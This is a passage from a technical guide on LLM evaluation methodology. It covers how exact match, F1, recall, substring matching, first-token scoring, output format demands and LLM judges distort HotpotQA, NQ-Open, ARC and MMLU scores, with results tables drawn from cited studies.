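| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |

The two tests also used different settings for generating text, so the example may not have caused the whole change. Still, three models that tied in one test were up to 26 points apart in the other.

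## Asking for a short answer on HotpotQA

HotpotQA's stored answers average two or three words, but an instruction-tuned model given only the question and the cue "Answer:" has no instruction to be that brief. The evaluator has to ask for a short answer, show the model examples, or find a way to score long replies fairly.

### Why a correct sentence fails

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* gives the example of a user who asks where the pop group One Direction are from. The stored answer is "London, England", and GPT-3.5's reply begins "One Direction are from London, England". After normalisation, the stored answer has two words and this sentence has six, including both of the stored ones:

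- EM = 0, because the two strings differ
- precision = 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33
- recall = 2 ÷ 2 = 1
- F1 = 2 × 0.33 × 1 ÷ (0.33 + 1) = 0.5

GPT-3.5 then added a remark about Mullingar, an Irish town, which lowered the F1 of the whole reply to 0.36.

When a reply contains the whole stored answer, its F1 depends only on length. If the stored answer has r words and the reply has n, then

F1 = 2r ÷ (n + r)

F1 falls below 0.5 once the reply is more than three times as long as the stored answer. For an average HotpotQA answer, that limit is about seven words, and few full sentences are that short.

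One HotpotQA question asks for the theatre where the composer and lyricist of the musical "Big Fish" is a residential artist. The dataset's answer is "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, gave the first reply below to a prompt that didn't mention length. It repeated most of the question and also named the composer, Andrew Lippa. The other two replies are invented.

| Instruction about the form | Reply | EM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
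|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A sentence ending "at the Ars Nova Theater in New York City" | 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.26 |
| "Answer in a few words" | "At the Ars Nova Theater" | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
| "Give only the answer span" | "Ars Nova Theater" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Alpaca's sentence has 20 words without the articles, and only three of them match the reference answer. A model that wrongly answered "Lincoln Center Theater" would get an F1 of 0.33 for the word "theater", more than Alpaca got for its correct answer. Asking for a few words recovers most of the F1 but none of the EM, because a single extra "at" prevents an exact match. Even a model that follows the third instruction can fail on EM, for example by writing "Ars Nova" or using the British spelling "Theatre".

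### Four models and an instruction that leaves the length open

The same study measured how much this matters. For each HotpotQA question, a search program picked eight passages from a collection of 5.2 million. It used the passages it had already found to look for the next ones. The prompt had no solved examples:

```
Please answer the following question given the following passages
- title: [title]
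[text]
(seven more passages in the same form)
Question: [question]
Answer:
```

These are the results on all the development questions. FiD is a much smaller model that the researchers trained on HotpotQA for comparison.

| Model | EM | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11B) | 58.12 | 71.14 | 71.28 |
| FiD | 48.43 | 60.16 | 60.55 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 16.27 | 33.45 | 57.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.66 | 22.49 | 66.77 |
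| Llama-2 (7B, chat version) | 1.39 | 15.15 | 69.75 |

GPT-3.5 got only about one question in 18 right by exact match (EM), but its replies contained, on average, two thirds of the words in the stored answer (its recall). Llama-2 ranks last by EM and second by recall. The two models with high EM had both trained on HotpotQA questions and so learned to give short answers. Their recall is 12 or 13 points above their EM, compared with 61 points for GPT-3.5. Most of GPT-3.5's gap therefore probably comes from answering in sentences instead of short phrases.

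Recall isn't the same as accuracy, so the researchers also had people judge 1,200 replies, 100 from each of the four instruction-tuned models on each of three benchmarks. They used only questions for which the search had found the right passage. Two graduate students judged each reply, with a third opinion when they disagreed. They accepted 961 replies and rejected 239. The table shows the average score that each method gave to the two groups:

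| Scoring method | Replies people accepted | Replies people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.89 | 0.13 |

EM accepted only 22% of the correct replies, though it also accepted just one of the wrong ones. F1 reached 0.5 for 39% of the correct replies. (The paper also gives 39% as the share that F1 wrongly rejects, but this can't be right, because 448 of the 961 correct replies, or 47%, had an F1 of 0.3 or less.)

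About 61% of those 448 replies were more elaborate than the stored answer. The next largest group, 11%, answered open questions, such as what the Watergate scandal was. Two good explanations may share few words, so asking for a short answer wouldn't help much with these questions, but HotpotQA should have few of them.

In the only other instruction they tried, which also didn't ask for brevity, the researchers told the models to reply "I don't know" if they could not find or infer the answer from the passages. GPT-3.5's recall on HotpotQA fell from 66.77 to 40.08 and Llama-2's from 69.75 to 47.56, while Flan-T5 lost less than two points and Alpaca almost nothing. When the right passages were in the prompt, GPT-3.5 declined to answer 41% of the time, up from 2%, and Llama-2 declined 62% of the time. An evaluator who added such a sentence as a precaution would change both the scores and the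 order of the models. The study doesn't show how asking for an answer span would have affected the results.

### What 64 examples taught InstructGPT

Solved examples can show a model the desired answer length without an instruction. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested this with InstructGPT on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The model answered from memory, once with no examples and once with 64 solved questions in the prompt. Two of the researchers judged the answers to 301 questions without knowing which system had written them, and could use a search engine.

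| Prompt | EM | F1 | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| Gain | 21.3 | 23.0 | 4.4 |

The examples nearly tripled the EM score but added 4.4 points by human judgement, or about 13 questions, and some of that may be chance. Most of the EM gain came from the form of the answers. Without examples, InstructGPT answered nearly as many questions correctly but worded its answers in ways that the script couldn't match. This fits Min and colleagues' results.

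Even with the examples, EM was still 42 points below human judgement. Kamalloo and colleagues also tested ten question-answering systems that search Wikipedia and found gaps of 13 to 22 points. Those systems give short answers, so much of their gap must have another cause, such as correct answers missing from the stored list. For example, the benchmark stores "Peking" as the former name of Beijing but not "Jicheng", which is also right. HotpotQA stores only one answer per question, so it will also reject some correct spans.

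The gap also changed the ranking. EM placed InstructGPT with examples below all ten search systems, while the human judges placed it above them.

### Three prompts for the same model

A newer comparison shows how much the wording of the request alone can do. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, compared programs that store a model's past interactions and retrieve them later. One of their benchmarks was LoCoMo, which asks about details from long personal conversations. They gave GPT-4o-mini the full conversation each time and changed only the prompt that asks for the answer:

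| Source of the answering prompt | F1 on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| The paper on SimpleMem, a memory system | 18.7 |
| The paper that introduced LoCoMo | 36.1 |
| A prompt asking for terse answers | 52.9 |

The difference is 34 points. In the main test, where an LLM judge scored the replies, the best and worst of ten methods were 21.5 points apart on LoCoMo. Someone who tests a new memory system with a terse prompt and compares it with older systems' F1 scores from papers that used wordier prompts could report a large improvement even if the new system's memory is no better.

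Chen and colleagues attribute the whole swing in scores to wordiness. This is plausible, but they don't report judged accuracy for the three prompts, so we can't rule out that one of them also produced better answers. They add that the gap is smaller on HotpotQA, though it doesn't vanish, because the stored answers there are short names and dates. They give no figure for this gap, and their explanation is incomplete. By the formula above, a sentence of a given length gets a lower F1 when the stored answer is shorter, so the gap can only be smaller on HotpotQA if models also reply more briefly there.

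### Search agents on HotpotQA

More direct evidence on HotpotQA comes from search agents, models that write their own search engine queries and read the results before answering. In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored several of them on the same development questions, using both EM and a measure they call generation accuracy, which accepts a reply if it contains the stored answer as a run of whole words or if an LLM judge finds the answer in it.

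The Search-R1 agent is a single model trained both to search and to answer, with a reward for exact matches. In s3, Jiang and colleagues trained a model only to search, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model answers from the documents it finds. They also gave the documents found by Search-R1 to an instruction-tuned model of this kind.

| Model that searched | Model that answered | EM | Generation accuracy |
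|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-7B | Search-R1-7B | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| Search-R1-7B | Claude 3 Haiku | 11.2 | 62.0 |
| s3 | Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1 | 62.4 |
| s3 | Qwen2.5-7B | 21.8 | 59.0 |
| s3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 | 57.1 |

Letting Claude answer from Search-R1's documents cut the exact match (EM) score by three quarters but raised generation accuracy by 7 points. Search-R1 scores 32 points higher than s3 with Claude on EM but 8 points lower on generation accuracy, so the ranking of the two agents depends on the metric. Search-R1 had learned to write answers in the same form as the benchmark's stored answers, which helps on the benchmark but has little to do with searching.

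To find out which measure is more reliable, Jiang and colleagues had people judge 1,000 answers from HotpotQA and five similar benchmarks. Generation accuracy accepted 96.4% of the answers that people considered correct, while exact match (EM) accepted 15.8%. These percentages don't count the wrong answers that each measure accepts, and EM accepts few of those.

Using EM as a training reward can also lower accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues trained the s3 searcher with EM as the reward, its generation accuracy averaged 50.5% over the six benchmarks, compared with 58.9% when they used generation accuracy as the reward. Under EM, a search that found the right document received no reward if the answering model put the answer in a sentence.

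Their prompt for the answering model already included an instruction to reply directly "without any other text". Claude's EM of 11% suggests that this wasn't specific enough, since a model can follow it and still answer in a complete sentence.

### Getting the model to write a span

An instruction should therefore describe the form of the benchmark's reference answers. For HotpotQA, it might ask for only "yes", "no", or the name, date, number or other short phrase that answers the question. Such an instruction is easy to add and lets the evaluator keep the standard metrics. None of the studies above tests HotpotQA with and without such an instruction while holding everything else fixed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The results on LoCoMo and NQ-Open suggest a large effect for models that normally answer in sentences, though models that already answer in a couple of words have little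 to gain.

No instruction can make every answer match the stored one, because stored answers don't follow a consistent rule. *LongRAG* (Jiang, Ma and Chen, 2024) lists examples from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. One stored answer is the surname "Hirschman", where the paper's system wrote "Albert O. Hirschman". Another is "Indianapolis, Indiana", where it wrote "Indianapolis". Both of the system's answers were correct, but the first was longer than the stored answer and the second was shorter.

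Jiang, Ma and Chen's system obtains short answers in two steps. GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro first reads about 30,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and writes an answer of a few words to a few sentences. A second prompt shows the model eight examples of long answers with their short versions, and asks it to shorten its own answer. For one question, it has to reduce a sentence about the Philadelphia Eagles' last Super Bowl to the date. They report that asking for the short answer straight away often lowered performance on long texts, but don't say by how much. For texts under about 1,000 tokens, they ask for the short answer directly.

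The second step requires another run of the model and can introduce its own errors, such as picking the wrong name from a correct sentence. But an evaluator can use the first reply to check where an error arose, which isn't possible if the model is told to give only the span.

LongRAG's published score of 64.3% "EM" on HotpotQA also depends on a looser rule. It accepts any reply of fewer than five tokens if the reply contains the stored answer or the stored answer contains the reply. Accepting "Indianapolis" this way is fair, but the rule would also accept "Chief" for "Chief of Protocol", the stored answer to another HotpotQA question. Jiang, Ma and Chen checked by hand that the rule captures valid alternative forms of the answers. They compared their score with the ordinary EM of systems trained on HotpotQA, arguing that the looser rule would make little difference to those systems' scores.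 However, FiD's recall was 12 points above its EM, so trained systems might also gain something.

### Accepting longer replies

Evaluators can instead leave the model's reply unrestricted and check it for the stored answer. They can use recall, which gives partial credit, or substring matching, which requires the whole stored answer to appear in one piece. Among measures based on shared words, recall correlated best with the 1,200 human judgements. Its rank correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.53 for substring matching, 0.47 for F1 and 0.27 for EM. GPT-4 as a judge reached 0.67.

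Both methods ignore everything else in the reply. Here are three more invented answers to the question about "Big Fish":

| Reply | EM | F1 | Recall | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ars Nova" | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | No |
| "It is not the Ars Nova Theater" | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | Yes |
| "Ars Nova Theater, Lincoln Center Theater or Public Theater" | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | Yes |

Substring matching can reject a good answer and accept a denial or a list of guesses. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* acknowledges the problem with denials but notes that models usually answer in the affirmative. Hedging is a more realistic concern, because adding words to a reply can raise its recall but never lower it. Recall therefore favours models that mention more names. Llama-2 scored 3 points higher than GPT-3.5 on recall, but its lower F1 suggests that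 it wrote longer replies, which may explain the lead.

Some of Llama-2's recall on HotpotQA almost certainly came from replies that the researchers counted as refusals. With the instruction that allowed "I don't know", the model had the right passages for 79% of the questions but answered only 38% of those. To reach its recall of 47.56 from answers alone, it would have needed full marks on all of those answers and on more than 80% of the questions for which the search had failed, which is very unlikely.

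Methods that accept any reply containing the stored answer work especially badly on HotpotQA's comparison questions. If a question asks which of two people is older, a reply that names both will be marked correct, whichever one the model chooses. If the stored answer is "no", a reply saying there is "no information" in the passages is also accepted. If the program compares characters instead of whole words, so is "I don't know", because "know" contains "no". Jiang and colleagues removed yes/no questions from their training data because their matching rule would accept "not true" for "true". Evaluators who use substring matching on HotpotQA should score comparison questions separately.

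An LLM judge can handle negation, lists and alternative names, and recent studies often use one. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (Li, Saparina and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to judge HotpotQA answers because acceptable answers vary, although it used the sum of F1 and EM as the reward in training. The judge marked 91.3% of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers correct when the prompt contained only the evidence sentences. Chen and colleagues also replaced F1 with a judge on HotpotQA, for the reason their LoCoMo test had shown.

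Model judges also tend to favor long answers. When Kamalloo and colleagues used InstructGPT to judge its own answers, it scored the version prompted without examples higher, at 77.1% against 67.8%, although people had preferred the version with examples. Without examples, the model wrote longer answers and sometimes included invented details. InstructGPT accepted 30 such answers that people had rejected, while GPT-4 accepted 9 of them.

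It makes sense to ask for a span, compute EM and F1, and then score the same replies by recall or with a judge as a check. If EM is low and the second score is high, the evaluator should read some replies before concluding that the model can't answer the questions. If both are low, shorter answers are unlikely to help.

### When a short answer costs accuracy

A demand for a short answer can also make a model answer worse. To answer the question about "Big Fish", a model has to identify Andrew Lippa and then work out which theatre he belongs to. If its first word has to be part of the answer, it must do both before it writes anything. Jiang and colleagues tested three models on HotpotQA without any search, once answering directly and once reasoning step by step first:

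| Model | EM, direct | EM, with reasoning | Generation accuracy, direct | Generation accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 24.2 | 8.8 | 35.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 13.4 | 28.1 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.5 | 12.3 | 30.2 | 32.9 |

When Claude reasoned before answering, its EM fell sharply but its generation accuracy rose by 13 points. The real gain may be smaller, since a reply that reasons about two candidates is more likely to contain the stored answer by accident. The Qwen models gained about 3 points in generation accuracy, and their EM also rose.

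Asking for a short answer should reduce accuracy most when the question takes several steps, the text is long and the model has nowhere else to reason. The effect should be small when the prompt contains a short passage with the answer in it. With reasoning models, asking for a short reply doesn't necessarily shorten the reasoning they do beforehand. With other models, the evaluator can ask for the reasoning first and the answer span on a separate last line, and score only that line.

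## Required output form and answer extraction

Evaluators may ask for a single letter, a JSON object (a standard format that programs can read), a marked field such as "answer:", or reasoning followed by an answer. The choice can change how much reasoning the model does before answering, what text it writes, and what the extraction rule finds in that text, but a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these effects.

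In the invented replies below, every model knows that Earth's core is mostly iron, option B in the earlier ARC question.

| Form demanded | Reply | Extraction rule | Answer recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare letter | "Certainly! It's B." | First capital letter from A to E | C, from "Certainly" |
| JSON | {"answer": "B"} between markdown code fences | Strict JSON parser | None |
| A marked field | "Answer: iron" | A letter from A to E after "answer:" | None |
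| Reasoning, then a letter | "The core is metal, so it can't be A", cut off by the token limit | Last capital letter from A to E | A |

Code fences are the lines of three backticks that mark code in markdown. They make no difference to a human reader, but a strict JSON parser rejects them.

### Parse rate and accuracy among parsed outputs

If an output without a valid answer counts as wrong, the score is a product:

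accuracy = parse rate × accuracy among parsed outputs

Suppose two models both score 45%. The first has a parse rate of 50% and gets 90% of its parsed answers right, while the second has a parse rate of 100%. The evaluator should look at the instruction or the extraction rule for the first model, and at wrong answers for the second.

Measuring accuracy only among parsed outputs does not correct for parsing failures, because a model may follow the required form more often on easy questions. A high parse rate can also mislead, because a reply counts as parsed whenever the rule finds something, even if that is not the answer the model gave. Two of the four replies in the table therefore count as parsed.

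The evaluator has to read a sample of the failures, including replies that the program parsed and marked wrong. Some will be wrong answers, but others may be right answers that the extraction rule missed or misread, replies that were cut off by the token limit, or refusals. Rescoring the same stored replies with a better rule shows how much of the loss came from extraction, since nothing else has changed. Any remaining difference in score between two output forms comes from what the model wrote.

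### Five output forms and four models

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on seven benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Each prompt required one of five answer forms: only the final answer, a JSON object with one key, lines of named fields, lines of named fields between begin and end markers, or reasoning followed by a line starting with "answer:". Each model answered 200 questions per benchmark five times in each form, for a total of 140,000 replies.

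The Format Sensitivity Index is the format spread over these five forms, on a scale from 0 to 1. A companion index does the same for the parse rate. These are the averages over the seven benchmarks:

| Model | Spread in accuracy | Spread in parse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Phi-4's result comes largely from code fences. The JSON prompt included the instruction "No markdown", but 85.3% of Phi-4's replies began with a fence. Only 2.8% of its replies could be parsed, and its accuracy was 0.7%, far below chance, which is another sign that the program wasn't extracting the answers. About a quarter of the parsed replies were right, but they are too few to infer much about the rest.

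Deleting the fences before parsing would probably have recovered most of the answers. The tolerant rule in Mehta's appendix, which takes the first letter from A to E, would usually work inside a fence too, so the program apparently required valid JSON first. That is a reasonable test for someone whose software needs valid JSON, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Phi-4 knows the answers to ARC questions.

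Accuracy and parse rate had a correlation of 0.825 across all combinations of model, benchmark and form. After controlling for all three, a parse rate 10 points higher went with an accuracy about 8 points higher. This is partly because an unparsed reply can't count as correct.

A more serious limitation is that the study cut off every reply after 24 tokens, which is fewer than 24 words. A model that was asked to reason first would never reach the "answer:" line if it wrote two sentences of reasoning. The cap also leaves hardly any room to work through the problems in GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark among the seven. Mehta recorded the length of the replies but doesn't report how many hit the limit, so the results can't show whether reasoning first helps or harms.

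They also do not show why Qwen was so steady. It is by far the largest of the four models, and its developers may also have trained it better on structured output.

### The first token and the written answer

Evaluators can avoid parsing by comparing the probabilities of the option letters at the start of the reply. But an instruction-tuned model may start with other words, as in "Sure, the answer is B", and the most probable letter at the start may then differ from the answer the model would have written.

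Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable letter differs from the answer the model goes on to write. They gave six instruction-tuned models the MMLU questions and told them to "only give a single letter".

| Model | Letter and written answer differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 41.0 | 34.9 |
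| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2% | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3 | 65.9 |

Scoring by the first token gives every model a lower score than the other method does, by 6 or 7 points for the smaller Llama-2 models. Mixtral's two scores differ by less than half a point even though the methods disagree on 9% of the questions, so similar totals don't show that two methods extracted the same answers.

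On a second dataset, 414 opinion survey questions, telling the models more firmly to start with a letter generally brought the two methods closer, but showing them an example of the desired form could move the methods further apart. When the prompt contained a dummy question with "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded C as Llama-2-70B's answer about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the firm instruction. Evaluators can also write the opening words of the reply, such as "The best answer is", so that a letter is the natural next token. lm-evaluation-harness has a field for this.

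Scoring written answers requires an accurate way to extract the chosen option. On the survey replies, simple string matching identified the option correctly 55% of the time. A Mistral model did so 35% of the time with no examples, 72% with four examples, and 99% after training on 1,000 labelled replies. An evaluator who switches to written answers but keeps a crude extraction rule may get less accurate results than before.

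Wang, Ma and colleagues also found that the written answers of five of the six models changed less when they reordered the survey options. *Look at the Text* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from further tests. It found the two methods equally robust only for Mistral, whose first token matched its written answer. But some of the consistency may come from refusals. Llama-2-7B refused about half the survey questions, and a model that refuses regardless of the option order gets a perfect consistency score. Llama-2-7B also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers scored zero, while the first-token method still recorded a letter each time.

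All six models date from 2023. Newer models may follow a request for a single letter more reliably, but Lim and Lim's tests produced invalid labels, so evaluators still have to check for them.

### Does JSON make models reason worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reason significantly worse when they have to answer in formats such as JSON or XML. They compared a provider's JSON mode, a written instruction to use a format, and an ordinary reply that a model then converts to the format. Converting the reply afterwards barely lowered scores. Requiring a format sometimes helped with classification. They also found that JSON mode clearly raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis benchmark, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

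In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from the company .txt, Kurt points out that the prompts for ordinary and structured output were different. For example, a JSON prompt for the task of joining the last letters of four names contained the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe any tool or mention JSON. The company has a commercial interest in the question because it makes Outlines, a program that forces a model's output into a given structure, but readers can check Kurt's objections.

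The ordinary replies also had an advantage, because Tam and colleagues used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to find the answers in them. Kurt took one set of their recorded replies to the letter task and scored it in three ways:

| Extraction method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strict text pattern | 35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% |
| Wider set of text patterns | 61% |

The replies are identical, so the whole 26-point difference comes from extraction. The wider patterns may seem slightly better than they are, since he wrote them after seeing the replies they had to match.

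He then ran Llama-3-8B again with better prompts. Structured output scored 78% against 77% for unstructured output on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on the letter task, and 44% against 41% on a task about tracking swapped objects. The gain on the letter task is about six of 150 questions. These results undermine the claim of a large loss for this model, but they are weak evidence for his own claim that structure improves performance. Castillo tested Gemini separately in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*. Gemini scored 97.2% on the swapped-objects task with ordinary replies and 86.2% with a JSON schema, which specifies the fields the output must contain.

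Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated two possible causes that earlier studies had mixed. One is the request for a format in the prompt. The other is constrained decoding, in which a program blocks every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

p(token | constraint) ∝ p(token) if the format allows the token, and 0 otherwise

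They tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. When a reply broke the format, they still searched it for the answer, so a missing bracket didn't make a right answer wrong. These are the averages for the six open models on three reasoning benchmarks:

| Condition | Replies in valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | not applicable | 61.5 |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3 |
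| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7 |

Accuracy dropped by about 4 points when the prompt asked for a format, even before the format was enforced. Enforcing the format made far more replies valid but didn't increase the number of correct ones, so invalid formatting can't explain most of the loss.

A likelier explanation is that the models did less step-by-step reasoning. Structured replies were shorter than ordinary ones in 71% of cases, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most. Accuracy fell significantly in 40 of 48 comparisons on MATH-500, where problems take many steps. On GPQA, which is multiple-choice, only 7 of 48 comparisons showed a significant effect in either direction. ARC and CommonsenseQA usually need even less reasoning than GPQA, so a simple JSON format should have little effect on their scores if the evaluator can parse the output.

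Separating the reasoning from the formatting recovered most of the loss. When the models answered freely and then reformatted their answers in a second step, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons with the one-step method and fell in two. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) separate reasoning from formatting within a single reply. Their program lets the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, then enforces the structure.

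Three of the four API models in *The Format Tax* lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a specific output format. But enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on MATH-500 by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." A program can parse this reply, so only checking replies by hand would reveal the problem.

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that JSON harms only models working near their limits. On GSM8K, which was easy for all four of his main models, JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points. The results were very different on the hardest MATH problems. The middle column below is for a prompt that asked for the same steps as the JSON prompt, but in ordinary prose.

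| Model | Step by step | Same steps in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Longer instructions explain only part of the loss, since the prose prompt did much better than the JSON prompt. Haiku's drop came largely from the token limit, which cut off its long JSON replies. GPT-4o-mini's drop remained when Fan gave it four times as many tokens.

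Fan nevertheless reports no parse failures among the generated replies. When his program couldn't read the JSON, it took the last number in the text. A solution that stops halfway usually contains a number, so it would still count as parsed, and the perfect parse rate hid much of what had gone wrong with Haiku.

Fan's explanation in terms of capacity is not entirely convincing. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate without JSON, so his measure of how close a model is to its limit doesn't predict which one JSON will harm. *The Format Tax* also found no loss when the same Haiku model was asked for JSON on MATH-500. Its format had fields only for the reasoning and the answer, whereas Fan's also required the known values, the approach and a check of every step. The amount of required text and the token limit may matter more than JSON itself. Fan's evidence on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7,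 is a drop of seven correct answers out of 133 on competition mathematics.

Four ways of getting an answer from GPT-4o-mini on 100 of the hard problems show how much room to reason matters:

| Output form | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| The provider's JSON mode, no set fields | 51% | 436 |
| JSON with many required fields | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

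A forced function call requires the model to reply only with inputs for another program, and the model wrote these without reasoning first. An evaluator who uses this mode because it always gives a readable answer may end up measuring how well the model guesses instead of how well it reasons. The order of JSON fields could also matter, because a model that has to fill in "answer" before "reasoning" commits to an answer before it writes out any reasoning.

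Output format can also lower scores on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, the same long JSON format lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 19.3 points and GPT-4o's by 10.7, though Sonnet and Haiku each gained a point or two. Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues (2026), who found no causal effect of the output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Overall, the evidence fits a loss that depends on the model, the task and the space for reasoning, rather than a fixed penalty for JSON.

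### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring artefact?

Hua and colleagues attribute much of the reported prompt sensitivity to scoring, because ARC-Challenge results became much steadier across their 12 templates when models wrote their answers and an LLM judge marked them. Comparing option probabilities may have worked so badly because five of the templates tell the model to write a phrase such as "I have chosen option" before the label. If the evaluator compares the probabilities of the labels as the next token, it scores the model on something the prompt told it not to write yet. Wang, Ma and colleagues had measured this mismatch.

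Results for two older models in Hua and colleagues' appendix fit this explanation. Scoring with the judge raised Llama-2-7B's average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.9% and cut its standard deviation across templates from 14.1 points to 1.8. Mistral-7B v0.1, whose first token matches its written answer much more often, gained less than 2 points, and its standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 1.0.

Their open-ended benchmarks better isolate the effect of the judge because the models write an answer under both methods. On MATH, where the fixed rule recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, the rank correlation was 0.96 with both the rule and the judge. On NarrativeQA, which asks for short answers about stories, it rose from 0.59 with token F1 to 0.87 with the judge. (The paper's text gives 0.40 for token F1, but its table gives 0.59.) A good rule can be as stable as a judge, but a judge helps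 most when correct answers vary in wording, as they do on HotpotQA.

Some sensitivity remains even with a judge. On GPQA, the rank correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, well below the 0.92 on ARC-Challenge. With only 198 questions, chance could explain part of this. Human markers provide more direct evidence. They read one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and Hua and colleagues counted the questions on which every template led to the same verdict:

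| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict with all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma-2-9B | 80% |
| GPQA | Gemma-2-9B | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |

On almost half of the GPQA questions, Gemma-2's answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. A rigid extraction rule or random sampling can't be the cause, because people marked these answers and the model always chose its most probable token. Such changes in individual answers can largely cancel out in the total score, as they can when the options are reordered.

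Hua and colleagues are therefore largely right about total scores on an easy benchmark such as ARC-Challenge, where poor scoring accounted for most of the spread, but their data don't support the same conclusion about individual answers to hard questions.

### How reliable the judges are

An LLM judge marking a reply to an ARC question only has to recognise which option the reply gives. On ARC-Challenge, the judge's agreement with the human majority was 0.98, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give). On NarrativeQA it was 0.67, but agreement among the humans was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

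The choice of judge can add to measured prompt sensitivity. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own ARC-Challenge answers, the standard deviation of its scores across templates was 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges mark against the stored answer or against what they learned in training. For each question they took from four question-answering datasets, they wrote one sentence that agreed with the stored answer and one that agreed with a false replacement. Each of 13 judges marked both sentences, first against the stored answer and then against the replacement. The table shows how often four of the judges gave the right verdict on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

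| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

Random guessing would give 50%. The judges' most common error was rejecting a sentence that matched the replacement. This problem almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given itself, so the judges could follow the procedure when it didn't conflict with their own knowledge. Detailed instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem.

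Random replacements are an extreme test. Replacing the stored answer with a plausible false one reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. The problem still matters for HotpotQA, where some stored answers may be wrong or out of date. A judge that relies on its own knowledge may overrule such an answer, or it may reject a reply that matches a stored answer that is correct but surprising. Either way, the score no longer measures agreement with the benchmark.

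Rewording the judge's instruction can also change its verdicts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges with pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" To avoid blaming the wording for random variation, they also repeated the same instruction:

effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical requests

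On factual statements, the average effect was −5.7 points. One Gemini Flash model gave the same verdict on 99.6% of statements when asked twice in the same words, but on 89.6% when the wording changed. The effect was −18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

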